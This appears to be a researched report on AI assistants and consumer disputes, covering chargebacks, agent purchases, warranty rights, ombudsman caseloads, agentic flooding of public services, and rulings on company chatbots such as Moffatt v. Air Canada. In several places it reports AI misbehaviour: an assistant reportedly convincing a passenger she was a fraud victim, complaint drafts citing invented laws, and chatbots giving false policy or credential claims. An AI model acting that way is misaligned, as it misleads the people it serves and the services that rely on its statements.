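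AI agents affect merchants much as AI assistants affect consumers. Suppose contesting the $240 chargeback takes $30 worth of an employee's time. Contesting it is worthwhile if the shop has more than a 12.5% chance of winning. If an AI agent does the work for $3, that threshold falls to 1.25%. The shop would then contest almost every chargeback, including those it would once have accepted as probably right.

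Buyers can expect more rebuttals as a result, and a buyer who leaves one unanswered may lose. In the case of the missing jacket, a well-written letter from the seller still can't replace proof of delivery. But the seller might include the terms of sale, a record of the buyer's logins and a tracking number, and a hurried bank employee could mistake the number of documents for proof. A useful assistant would point out in two sentences that none of them shows a delivery to the buyer's address.

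Merchants can also learn from the cases they lose. Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026) reports that since March 2026, merchants using Shopify's payment service have been able to read, when available, memos in which the cardholder's bank explains why it opened a chargeback or decided for the cardholder. A merchant that handles hundreds of disputes can use these memos to improve its next rebuttal. Most consumers rarely dispute a charge and have no such record to learn from, though an AI assistant provider with many users could build one.

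### Purchases made by AI agents

An assistant may also have made the disputed purchase. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that since September 28, 2026, AI agents in a shopper's browser have been able to complete a Shopify checkout once the shopper agrees. The agents can also change the delivery address and apply discount codes. The feature was on by default, and Shopify's documentation doesn't describe a way for merchants to turn it off.

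If the agent orders the jacket correctly and it never arrives, the shop still has to prove delivery. If the agent orders the wrong size and the shop sends it, the shop has kept its side of the contract, so the buyer must rely on the returns policy or the agent's provider.

The hardest case is an agent that exceeds its instructions, such as one that buys a $240 jacket when the buyer told it to spend no more than $150. US credit-card law protects a cardholder against "unauthorized use", defined as use by a person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The CFPB's commentary adds that a cardholder who gives the card to a family member or coworker is liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

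By analogy, the buyer would have to pay for the agent's mistake. But the commentary refers to people, not software, and state law decides whether someone has authority, so the outcome is uncertain until a court or regulator addresses the question. Keeping the jacket would be a benefit to the buyer, which could weaken a challenge to the charge. The buyer has a stronger case if a fraudster took control of the agent, because under the commentary a purchase initiated through fraud is unauthorised.

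In a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by a payments company, 31% did not know who is responsible when an AI purchase goes wrong (cited in Pincovski, 2026, *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*).

Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, argues that merchants have plenty of evidence that an AI agent acted but often can't show that a person authorised it to. On November 25, 2026, Shopify announced that it now gives merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026).

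An order placed by an AI agent in the shopper's own browser may match the shopper's earlier purchases in login, device and internet address. Those matches could help a merchant defeat a fraud claim under Visa's rule even if the shopper never approved the order. Better evidence of authorization would show the item, price and delivery address the shopper saw, and when they agreed.

The consumer needs that record as much as the shop does. An assistant that buys things should save the buyer's instructions, the spending limit and the final confirmation where the buyer can find them. If the limit was $150 and the buyer was charged $240 without approving it, the record is the buyer's best evidence against the charge. If the buyer did approve it, the assistant should use the record to avoid drafting a false dispute.

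## Refused warranty claims and refused returns

A chargeback is rarely possible for a product that fails after a year, because the card networks' deadlines have usually passed. Suppose a laptop's hinge breaks in month 14 of normal use, and the maker says its warranty lasted 12 months. Even if that is true, the buyer may be entitled to a free repair, because the law can give rights that outlast the warranty.

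### The maker's warranty and the buyer's legal rights

A maker's warranty is usually voluntary, and the maker decides how long it lasts and which faults it covers. In Britain and the EU, the buyer also has statutory rights against the shop that sold the product, and the shop can't escape them by pointing to the maker's warranty. A buyer there whose warranty claim has been refused should therefore write to the shop next, rather than send the maker a better letter.

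In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires goods to be of satisfactory quality, which includes being reasonably durable. Buyers have six years to sue, as they do under Section 75, but this doesn't mean that every laptop must last six years. If a fault appears within six months of delivery, the law presumes it was there from the start unless the shop proves otherwise. By month 14, the buyer has to prove that the fault was there from the start. A buyer who succeeds can first ask for a repair or replacement. If that fails, the buyer can keep the laptop at a reduced price or return it for a refund, from which the shop may deduct an amount for the months of use.

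EU law makes the seller liable for at least two years for faults that existed at delivery. It presumes that a fault appearing in the first year existed at delivery, and member states may extend this period to two years. France has extended it, so a French shop would have to show that the hinge was sound when it sold the laptop. In Germany, which has kept the one-year period, the buyer would have to show that the hinge was already faulty. For purchases from July 31, 2026, a newer directive adds a year to the seller's liability if the seller repairs the product.

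American buyers have less protection. Under state law, most sales by a shop carry an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and buyers typically have four years from delivery to sue. The federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act of 1975 doesn't require anyone to offer a written warranty, but it bars a maker that does from disclaiming the implied warranty altogether. If the written warranty is "limited", the maker may shorten the implied warranty to the same length, provided the limit is reasonable and clearly stated. With a 12-month limited warranty, both warranties can therefore have expired when the hinge breaks at 14 months.

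Some states, however, don't allow makers to shorten the implied warranty, and federal rules require any written warranty that shortens it to include a notice of this. California courts have also allowed some claims over hidden defects that existed at the time of sale but appeared later. Some states let buyers bring an implied-warranty claim only against the business that sold them the product. A shop that gives no written warranty of its own can often exclude implied warranties by selling goods "as is", though some states forbid this.

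| Where the buyer lives | Whom to claim against | How long the right lasts | Who must prove the cause in month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The shop | Six years to sue (five in Scotland) | The buyer |
| Germany | The shop | Two years | The buyer |
| France | The shop | Two years | The shop |
| Spain | The shop | Three years | The shop |
| US | The maker or the shop, depending on the state and the contract | Often only as long as the written warranty | The buyer |

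As in a card dispute, an assistant has to ask where the buyer lives. It also needs to know who sold the laptop and what the warranty says. It should check the buyer's email too, because the warranty claim may have been in time after all if the buyer told the maker about a loose hinge in month 11.

A buyer who has to prove that a laptop's hinge was defective needs evidence that it was badly made and that nobody dropped the laptop. An independent repairer can examine the laptop and write a report. An assistant can't inspect the hinge, but it can quickly find other owners' accounts of the same failure, which help to show a pattern. If the repair costs £150 and the buyer can't recover the £50 cost of a report, the report is worth buying only if it raises the chance of a free repair by more than 33 percentage points.

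### How fine print discourages claims

Many buyers would give up when the manufacturer refused their claim, especially after finding the words "12 months" in the warranty. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) tested how contract terms affect people who have a reason to complain. They used hypothetical cases in which a seller lies to a customer, who signs the contract without reading it.

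In one experiment, participants imagined buying a car and joining a payment plan that the salesperson said would save them money. The company then charged a $2.99 fee every two weeks, which wiped out the saving. The contract disclosed the fee to half the participants and didn't mention it to the others.

The salesperson's statement was equally misleading in both versions, but 73% of people whose contract disclosed the fee said they would just pay, compared with 15% of the others. Legal action was mentioned by 10% of those whose contract disclosed the fee and 57% of the others. Few of those who had seen the term planned to complain to the company or warn other customers, although they could do either without a legal case.

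Some of this pessimism was excessive. In a similar case, 84% of 57 members of the public expected a court to make the customer pay, but only 51% of 57 law students and lawyers from Harvard and Yale did. Still, the legally trained group was almost evenly split, so the customer's case was far from certain. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers based another scenario on a real mortgage dispute, in which a US court ruled against the borrowers because they should have read the agreement.

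In another experiment, some participants read a short explanation that the law may let customers out of a contract if they relied on a seller's deceptive statement, even if the written terms contradict it. The share who would simply accept the fee fell from 65% to 26%, and the share who mentioned legal action rose from 15% to 52%. Participants who read the explanation still felt more bound to pay than those whose contract had never mentioned the fee.

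These answers are about hypothetical disputes, and people may complain less often in real life than they say they would. The disputes also involved fraud, whereas the laptop's warranty may be honest. The buyer's mistake is to assume that all their rights end when the manufacturer's warranty does. Explaining the law would probably help here too, but the experiments did not test this.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers warn that a public information campaign would probably have less effect than their explanation, which participants read right after the facts of the case. An assistant can come closer to those conditions by explaining the law just after the maker has refused a claim.

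When asked afterwards, 98% of the participants who had read the explanation accepted that the law might let the customer out of the contract. This result is also a reason for caution, because an assistant that invents a right might be just as convincing.

### Returning goods without a receipt

A refusal isn't always final, even when the customer has no right to what they are asking for. In *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts* (Furth-Matzkin, 2022), 19 trained testers made 203 attempts to return clothing or accessories to 59 Chicago stores, all of which officially required a receipt for a refund. Other members of the research team had bought the items in cash for $20 to $30 each, and the testers brought them back unused, with tags but no receipt.

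The testers followed a memorised script. They told a clerk that they wanted to return the item and, if asked why, said they had realised they didn't need it. If the clerk offered anything less than a refund, they asked for a manager and requested a refund again. They then thanked the clerk or manager and left, whatever the answer.

The study's main purpose was to compare how stores treated Black and white customers. The testers were all students aged 18 to 25 who wore similar casual clothes, and they thought the study was about differences in return policies.

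| Result | White testers, first answer | White testers, final answer | Black testers, first answer | Black testers, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 9% | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Refund, store credit or exchange | 74% | 85% | 59% | 62% |

Staff offered something at once in about two-thirds of the visits. However, 61% of the stores' written policies already allowed credit or an exchange without a receipt, so an offer didn't necessarily break policy. A refund clearly did, and staff offered one at first in only about 6% of visits, a figure that rose to about 9% after the second request.

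Asking again also turned a complete refusal into some kind of offer in about 8% of all visits. Those testers would otherwise have left with nothing, so the figure is a reasonable measure of what asking again achieved in these stores. It doesn't show how well repeated emails or calls from an AI would work, since a clerk can ignore an email more easily than a customer at the counter.

Asking for a manager helped white testers more than Black testers. White testers who asked reached one about 82% of the time, compared with 59% for Black testers. Among those who reached a manager, about 34% of white testers and 19% of Black testers got a better offer. Some Black testers believed their race had affected how staff treated them, and Furth-Matzkin notes that this expectation could have influenced their own behaviour. But the gap already appeared in the clerks' first answers, after very little conversation.

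The published version, *Racial Discrimination in Retailers' Willingness to Accept Returns* (Furth-Matzkin, 2025), adds interviews with store clerks. The interviews suggest that clerks associate a customer's race with social status and expected behavior. Furth-Matzkin's *Banning Contractual Performance Discrimination* cites evidence of a similar pattern in home insurance, where insurers paid Black homeowners less often than comparable white homeowners and required more paperwork from them.

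*The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021; "nudnik" is Yiddish for a nag) reviews earlier research in which people with more education and higher incomes generally complained more. They also tended to know more about their rights and to feel more entitled to a remedy. A former clerk at a rug store told Furth-Matzkin that he sometimes waived the $100 delivery fee for customers who asked. He recalled that those customers were mainly white and that Black customers typically didn't ask.

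An assistant that prompted every customer to ask, and to keep asking, might narrow this gap but probably wouldn't close it. In Chicago, testers who used the same script and were equally persistent still got different answers. Written claims may only partly solve the problem, because they hide the customer's face but usually not their name and address.

A useful second letter about the broken hinge would go to the shop, name the buyer's statutory right, include the repairer's report and ask for a free repair by a set date. If the shop still refused, the assistant could ask why and check the shop's reasons against the evidence. If the repairer had concluded that a fall broke the hinge, the assistant should advise the buyer to drop the claim.

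### The Carnegie Mellon prototypes

Students at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the US organisation Consumer Reports to design assistants for this kind of dispute. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Consider How Agentic AI Could Service Consumers* describes the informal interviews they began with. Interviewees generally looked up their rights only after something had gone wrong, and then found company policies too dense to use. They wanted help building an argument. One man wanted "a little Karen", slang for a pushy complainer, while a woman doubted that a robot could be as forceful as she could.

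The students proposed three tools, according to Consumer Reports. Negotiation Helper would listen to a customer-service call and suggest what to say. Policy Assistant would search emails and web pages for relevant company policies, then use them to draft arguments. CR Wallet would track purchases and, with permission, contact companies about repairs or refunds.

A tool that reads only company policies could repeat the laptop buyer's mistake. It would find the 12-month limit in the maker's warranty and might conclude that the claim had expired, so it also needs to check the law that applies to the sale.

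The tests were very small. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Enhance AI Interactions Through User Trust* describes a first round in which five people each called a pretend agent of the internet provider Xfinity and received tips by text message during the call. This was a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person behind the scenes typically plays the computer. Most found the arguments based on company policy valuable, but all five found it overwhelming to read messages while talking.

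In the second round, ten people tried to get a television replaced. Six liked receiving tips before a call, and the other four were neutral. One felt uncomfortable quoting a policy, partly because they feared using it incorrectly. The students also tested an assistant that made the call itself, and they put deliberate mistakes in one version. Only half the participants noticed the mistakes. If all ten heard them, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

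A third round tested how people reacted to different mistakes. Participants generally forgave a wrong date but held the assistant and Consumer Reports responsible for an invented policy clause. About 70% wanted the assistant to handle calls without them, because they saw no point in using it if they had to listen.

No participant in these tests pursued a real claim, and Furth-Matzkin's experiments did not involve AI. None of this research measures whether an AI assistant helps people win warranty disputes or how much time it saves them.

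After the third round, the students dropped the requirement to listen. In the new design, the consumer checks personal details and the assistant's script before the call, approves key actions during it and receives a transcript afterwards. The laptop buyer could correct a sentence such as "I have never dropped it" in the script before the assistant says it to the shop.

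## Ombudsmen facing AI-written complaints

If the British laptop buyer paid by credit card and the bank refuses a Section 75 claim, the buyer can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A case handler reads both sides' evidence and gives an initial assessment, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The consumer pays nothing. The service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* sets the bank's fee at £680 per case, after a free allowance of £2,000.

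This fee gives consumers some of the leverage that arbitration fees gave FairShake's customers. Once a bank has used up its allowance, a £60 dispute that it has a 30% chance of losing costs it £680 + 0.3 × £60 = £698 on average. An assistant that makes it easy to go to the ombudsman therefore puts pressure on the bank even if the complaint is weak.

### What the Financial Ombudsman Service has seen

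In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) gave evidence on AI to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. The service said AI can help consumers organise a complaint, proofread it and overcome language barriers, and that clear, accurate submissions help staff resolve cases quickly. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes that AI can make a significant difference for some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions.

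Excessive or careless use of AI can make submissions very long or incoherent, and some cite laws, regulations or earlier ombudsman decisions that don't exist. Staff then have to check the citations, which rarely helps the consumer because the service decides what is fair and reasonable on the facts of each case. A missing bank statement can matter more than a page of legal argument.

From a small sample, the service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It did not give the sample size or explain how it recognised AI use. People who reply to an assessment may be more determined than other complainants, so the share among all complaints could be lower. Some of the replies were coherent and well argued.

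The service also reported that in some types of cases with heavy AI use, the parties took more entrenched positions, which affected how many cases went to a final decision. An assistant that has heard only one side may have convinced the consumer that the assessment is wrong, as Claude reportedly convinced the cruise passenger that she was a victim of fraud. But people who are already angry may also be more likely to use AI.

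The most extreme submissions came from professional representatives, such as claims management companies, which bring complaints for consumers and may take up to 30% of any compensation. Some responded to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained multiple inaccuracies. At two minutes a page, reading a reply that long would take almost seven hours.

The service tells consumers that inaccurate or irrelevant material may delay their case, because staff have to ask the consumer what they mean. It prefers consumers to describe their experience in their own words. The Energy Ombudsman's *Using AI to help with your energy dispute* (2026) similarly says AI should support the consumer's own account, not replace it.

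In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, Lipson advises Which? readers to learn their rights from a reputable source before they ask a chatbot for a draft. People who already know the rules are more likely to notice an invented one. Lipson also advises readers to give the chatbot a summary of the case and a timeline, then check the draft for accuracy, length and tone.

### Why its caseload fell

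AI use grew in 2025/26, but complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell by 30%, from 305,700 to 214,600, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. A fall in complaints about motor hire purchase and credit cards accounts for more than four-fifths of the drop. Many of the earlier complaints concerned commission on car loans, for which the FCA has since planned a separate compensation scheme. The service received about 400 commission complaints in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 14,400 a year earlier, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’*.

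Professional representatives brought around half of all complaints in 2024/25, up from a quarter the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS publishes annual report and accounts for 2024/25* (2025). In April 2025 the service began charging them. A representative now pays £80 if the consumer wins and £260 if the firm wins. Let p be the chance of winning and A the compensation. A representative that takes 30% can make a profit only if

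0.3 × p × A > £80 × p + £260 × (1 − p)

In 2024/25 the Financial Ombudsman Service decided about 27% of complaints from professional representatives in the consumer's favour. At that rate, the compensation has to exceed about £2,610 for the representative to cover even the charges, compared with £844 at a 60% chance of winning. The charges therefore discourage weak complaints and small ones most. Professional representatives brought about 37,100 complaints in July to September 2024 and 4,300 in the same months of 2025, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*.

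Quarterly figures from the Financial Ombudsman Service reveal a different trend among people who complained without any representative. Here, representatives include family and friends.

| Quarter | All complaints | With a representative | Without a representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 68,000 | 30,800 | 37,200 |
| July–September 2025 | 46,300 | 9,900 | 36,400 |
| October–December 2025 | 47,300 | 5,500 | 41,800 |
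| January–March 2026 | 53,000 | 5,000 | 48,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 53,600 | 5,500 | 48,100 |

Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, total complaints fell by 21%, but complaints without a representative rose by 29%. AI may have helped some of these people complain on their own, which lets them keep any compensation in full. The charges alone could also have led representatives to turn clients away. Other complaints had causes unrelated to AI, such as travel disruption linked to conflict in the Middle East.

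The total has since risen too. *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (Panayi, 2026) gives a total of 110,500 complaints for those six months, which implies about 56,900 in July to September, 23% more than a year earlier. The service began taking complaints about "buy now, pay later" credit in July. It expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

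Consumers normally have to complain to the firm before they go to the ombudsman, so a large increase in complaints should appear at firms first. No such increase had appeared by the end of 2025. *Financial services complaints creep up by 0.9%* (Jones, 2026) reports that firms have received between 1.7 million and 2.0 million complaints every half-year since 2021. AI might instead encourage more people to go to the ombudsman after the firm rejects their complaint.

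### Where complaints rose

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes between consumers and financial firms, received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. In Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, a spokesperson says some AI-written complaints contain irrelevant material or legal arguments that don't apply in Australia. Such material makes complaints take longer to handle, but it doesn't explain why more people complain. AFCA attributed the surge in banking and finance disputes to financial pressure and poor customer support (Tchetchenian, 2026, *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge*). Complaints about financial difficulty rose 17% in 2025–26 (Martin, 2026, *Home loan complaints jump as financial disputes hit record high*).

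The Property Ombudsman, which covers estate and letting agents and is separate from the UK's Housing Ombudsman, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists greater awareness of rights, housing reform and AI as causes, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

In the United States, complaints to the CFPB more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. AI could explain the whole increase only if people would not have filed more than half of the 2025 complaints without it. Liang and colleagues estimated that only 17.7% of complaint text was AI-assisted in August 2024. That share has probably grown since, but credit repair companies and influencers were also encouraging people to complain.

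The best evidence on whether AI leads more people to complain comes from the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. It received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before, so the increase made up about 27% of that year's complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that the ombudsman reviewed 200 files, half of them about residential conveyancing, and found signs of AI use in 51%. If that share held for all complaints, AI could explain the whole increase only if just over half of the people who used it would not have complained without it.

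A survey of 2,196 adults makes that unlikely. Among people who used AI to help decide whether to complain about a regulated service, 47% said it influenced them not to complain and 32% said it influenced them to complain. AI may therefore prevent more complaints than it causes. But the group was small, because only about 260 respondents had used AI for a complaint, and the question was not specifically about lawyers. People may also misjudge what they would have done without AI.

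The file review has a different weakness, because its signs of AI use identify careless use most easily. They included too much bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate and the lack of a clear request. A concise, accurate letter written with AI may look human. This bias could help explain why the ombudsman found a possible link between heavier AI use and complaints that were harder to resolve.

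### The study of agentic flooding

Other public services report such problems too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines services ranging from courts to tax offices, and defines agentic flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that substantially strains the service.

The search covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, and a researcher removed 78 of them. A second model then collected evidence on each remaining service, and the first model reviewed it sceptically, for up to five rounds. A person checked every recommendation to include or remove a case. To be included, a service had to meet three criteria:

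- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, such as by writing a complaint that people could submit online.
- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Figures on volume were not enough by themselves.
- A government source or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, and ten of them concerned regulatory complaints. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and half of cases showed both changes. In German social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

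Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent sources to make the same mistake. However, officials may have read the same news stories about AI, and an overstretched service may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own delays. Only 25 cases had figures on volume over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT's release. The study therefore does not establish how much of any surge AI caused. It may also miss services where nobody has publicly blamed AI.

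The strain so far is moderate. Governments responded in 56% of cases, introducing their own AI tools in 25% and making requests harder to submit in 17%, for example by blocking some internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to default to such barriers in a crisis because they are quick to introduce, even though they mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. The researchers recommend that governments act before a surge by checking which services are vulnerable, adding digital identity to the most exposed ones and establishing which responses are legal.

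### Overload or overdue claims

Buck (2026) presents the industry's concerns in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*. He accepts that AI helps consumers express legitimate complaints, but says it also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints that may be far more complex than the evidence behind them warrants.

AI-written complaints that take longer to handle can delay everyone, even if the total number of complaints stays the same. Suppose a team has 1,000 working hours a week, receives 200 complaints and spends five hours on each. If 35% of the complaints take an extra hour each, the team can finish only about 187 a week. After a year, the backlog has grown by about 680 cases, and new complainants wait more than three weeks longer, even if they wrote a short letter without AI.

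The counterargument is that the effort of complaining used to deter people with valid claims. In the UK survey described earlier, some consumers did nothing because they expected to fail. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that reduce demand, and that Britain's benefits department budgets based on past claim numbers. If a service can cope only because people with valid claims stay away, some of the extra demand consists of claims that should have been made earlier.

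The share of complaints upheld could help settle the argument, because many weak complaints should lower it. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 37% of complaints that consumers brought directly in 2024/25. In April to June 2026 it upheld 30% of all complaints outside motor finance commission, although few new complaints came from professional representatives by then. Complaints may have become weaker, but the mix of products had also changed, and some of the cases closed that spring may have come from representatives months earlier. The service's evidence to the FCA contains no separate success rate for AI-assisted complaints.

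More people can win even when the success rate falls. If 37% of 1,000 complaints succeed and 10% of another 300 do, the overall rate falls to about 31%, but 30 more people win. Whether this justifies the extra work depends on how much longer the first 1,000 people have to wait.

So far, the service has become faster. In the spring of 2026, it closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier. Staff may have gained more time from the drop in poorly prepared complaints from representatives than they lost to AI-written submissions.

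If delays grow, they may partly affect people who gain little from AI. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, 70% of under-35s who had made or considered a complaint used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s.

### Fees, length limits and identity checks

Suppose assistants have cut the hassle of complaining to the equivalent of £5 for two consumers. One has a strong claim for £30, with a 70% chance of winning, and the other has a weak claim for £200, with a 10% chance. Their expected gains of £21 and £20 both exceed £5, so both complain.

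| Rule | Expected cost of the strong £30 claim | Expected cost of the weak £200 claim | Who complains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | £5 | £5 | Both |
| £20 fee | £25 | £25 | Neither |
| £20 fee, refunded to winners | £11 | £23 | Only the consumer with the strong claim |

A refundable fee works better here because a consumer with a weak claim is more likely to lose the money. But it would not stop someone with a 10% chance of winning £1,000, and it would deter people who can't spare £20 or who wrongly expect to lose.

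Charging professional representatives avoids some of this harm, because they handle many cases and can judge their chances better, but it may still block valid claims. If the 32,800 complaints that disappeared between the summers of 2024 and 2025 had succeeded at the usual 27% rate, consumers would have won about 8,900 of them. Some of those consumers may have complained directly or may get money through the motor finance scheme, but others may have given up.

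Length limits would do more to reduce the complexity of cases than their number. A two-page limit on replies would rule out the 200-page response, but people could still file weak complaints because an assistant can shorten one in seconds. The limit would be hardest on people with complicated cases who write without help and might leave out an important fact. An ombudsman could reduce that risk by limiting the length of the argument but not the supporting documents, and by making exceptions for disabled people.

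Identity checks make it harder to file the same complaint under many names, and they let a service cap the number of requests per person. They do little about a single long complaint from a real person, which is closer to the problem the Financial Ombudsman Service describes. The checks would take most people with a valid claim a few minutes, but they could shut out someone without the right documents or a phone. A well-designed digital identity system can also fill in details the government already holds, which would make a valid claim easier to submit.

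The Financial Ombudsman Service plans to screen complaints more closely. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reports that the changes include a registration stage and new powers to dismiss certain cases. At registration, the service would check that a complaint meets its basic criteria. This would still take staff time, but it would not require consumers to pay a fee to complain.

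None of these measures requires working out whether AI wrote a complaint. British guidance on vexatious freedom-of-information requests similarly focuses on a request's burden, motive and value, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. A ban on AI-written complaints would shut out both the 200-page reply and a clear one-page letter from someone who struggles with English.

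## Companies' own AI agents in customer service

An AI agent now often gives the company's first answer to a complaint, long before the complaint reaches an ombudsman. The agent can settle a simple complaint in minutes, but it can also promise something the company later refuses to honour, or keep the customer from reaching anyone who could help.

### How a company agent handles a complaint

Suppose a customer complains that a streaming service charged them $60 twice. A company AI agent with access to the customer's account looks it up and finds both payments. It checks the company's written policy, which might allow refunds of duplicate charges within 90 days. If the agent can refund no more than $50 without approval, it has to pass the case to an employee.

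The customer can see only part of this:

| What the agent relies on | Purpose | What the customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Order or account record | To check what the customer bought, paid and reported | Receipts and statements, but not staff notes |
| Written policy | To decide whether the customer qualifies | The published terms, but not the internal manual |
| Limit on what it may grant | To cap refunds, credits and discounts | Nothing |
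| Rules for passing on a case | To decide when an employee takes over | Perhaps a button for reaching a person, but not the other triggers |

The limit serves the same purpose as the limits on first-level staff in Dukes and Zhu's model. A refusal may therefore mean only that the agent lacks the authority to pay. A consumer's assistant can ask which policy the refusal is based on and who can make an exception. It shouldn't rely much on what the agent says about its own limits, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

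Many companies use simple agents. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) describes chatbots that follow a decision tree or look for keywords, then give a preset answer. Others use a language model to write answers from the company's web pages. Either kind can explain a refund policy, but it can issue a refund only if the company has connected it to the payment system.

PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building handovers to human staff into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for companies that use Zendesk, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to keep customers talking to the AI.

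### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares.

The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, where an employee said the reduced fare was about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee discussed applying after travel.

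Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt did not accept it.

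Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms protected it.

Air Canada's first argument was that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or have to check one against the other. It also had not provided the contract terms it relied on.

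Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt met the reliance and loss requirements because they would not have flown at such short notice if they had known they would pay full fare.

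To calculate the loss, Rivers added taxes and charges to the $380 fares and concluded that the two flights should have cost $979.48. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he said Moffatt had paid, which left $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the award to $812.02. However, the two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be $10 too low.

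Air Canada made the case easier for the customer to win by providing no information about how its chatbot worked and no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a comment on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) regrets that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent. A company that produced its contract and records of how it had tested its chatbot might do better.

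The need to show reliance also limits the ruling. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises a refund to someone who bought a coat a week earlier. They didn't buy the coat because of the promise, so they may have no loss to claim under this rule, though another area of law might help them.

Moffatt's screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, and the airline's records might have been harder to obtain. An assistant that deals with a company's agent should save the whole conversation, with the date.

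### Rulings since Moffatt

In May 2026 a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar conclusion about advertising. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments. Its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, also work there as doctors. The company's chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training. The chatbot followed each answer with an offer to book an appointment.

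The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided to make the statements. Aesthetify also argued that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material from the company's website, and that users know AI makes mistakes.

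None of this persuaded the court, which treated the chatbot as a technical means that Aesthetify used to communicate with customers. After the complaint, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and had a filter added to remove the German word for "specialist" from its answers. The court found that this easy fix showed the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it.

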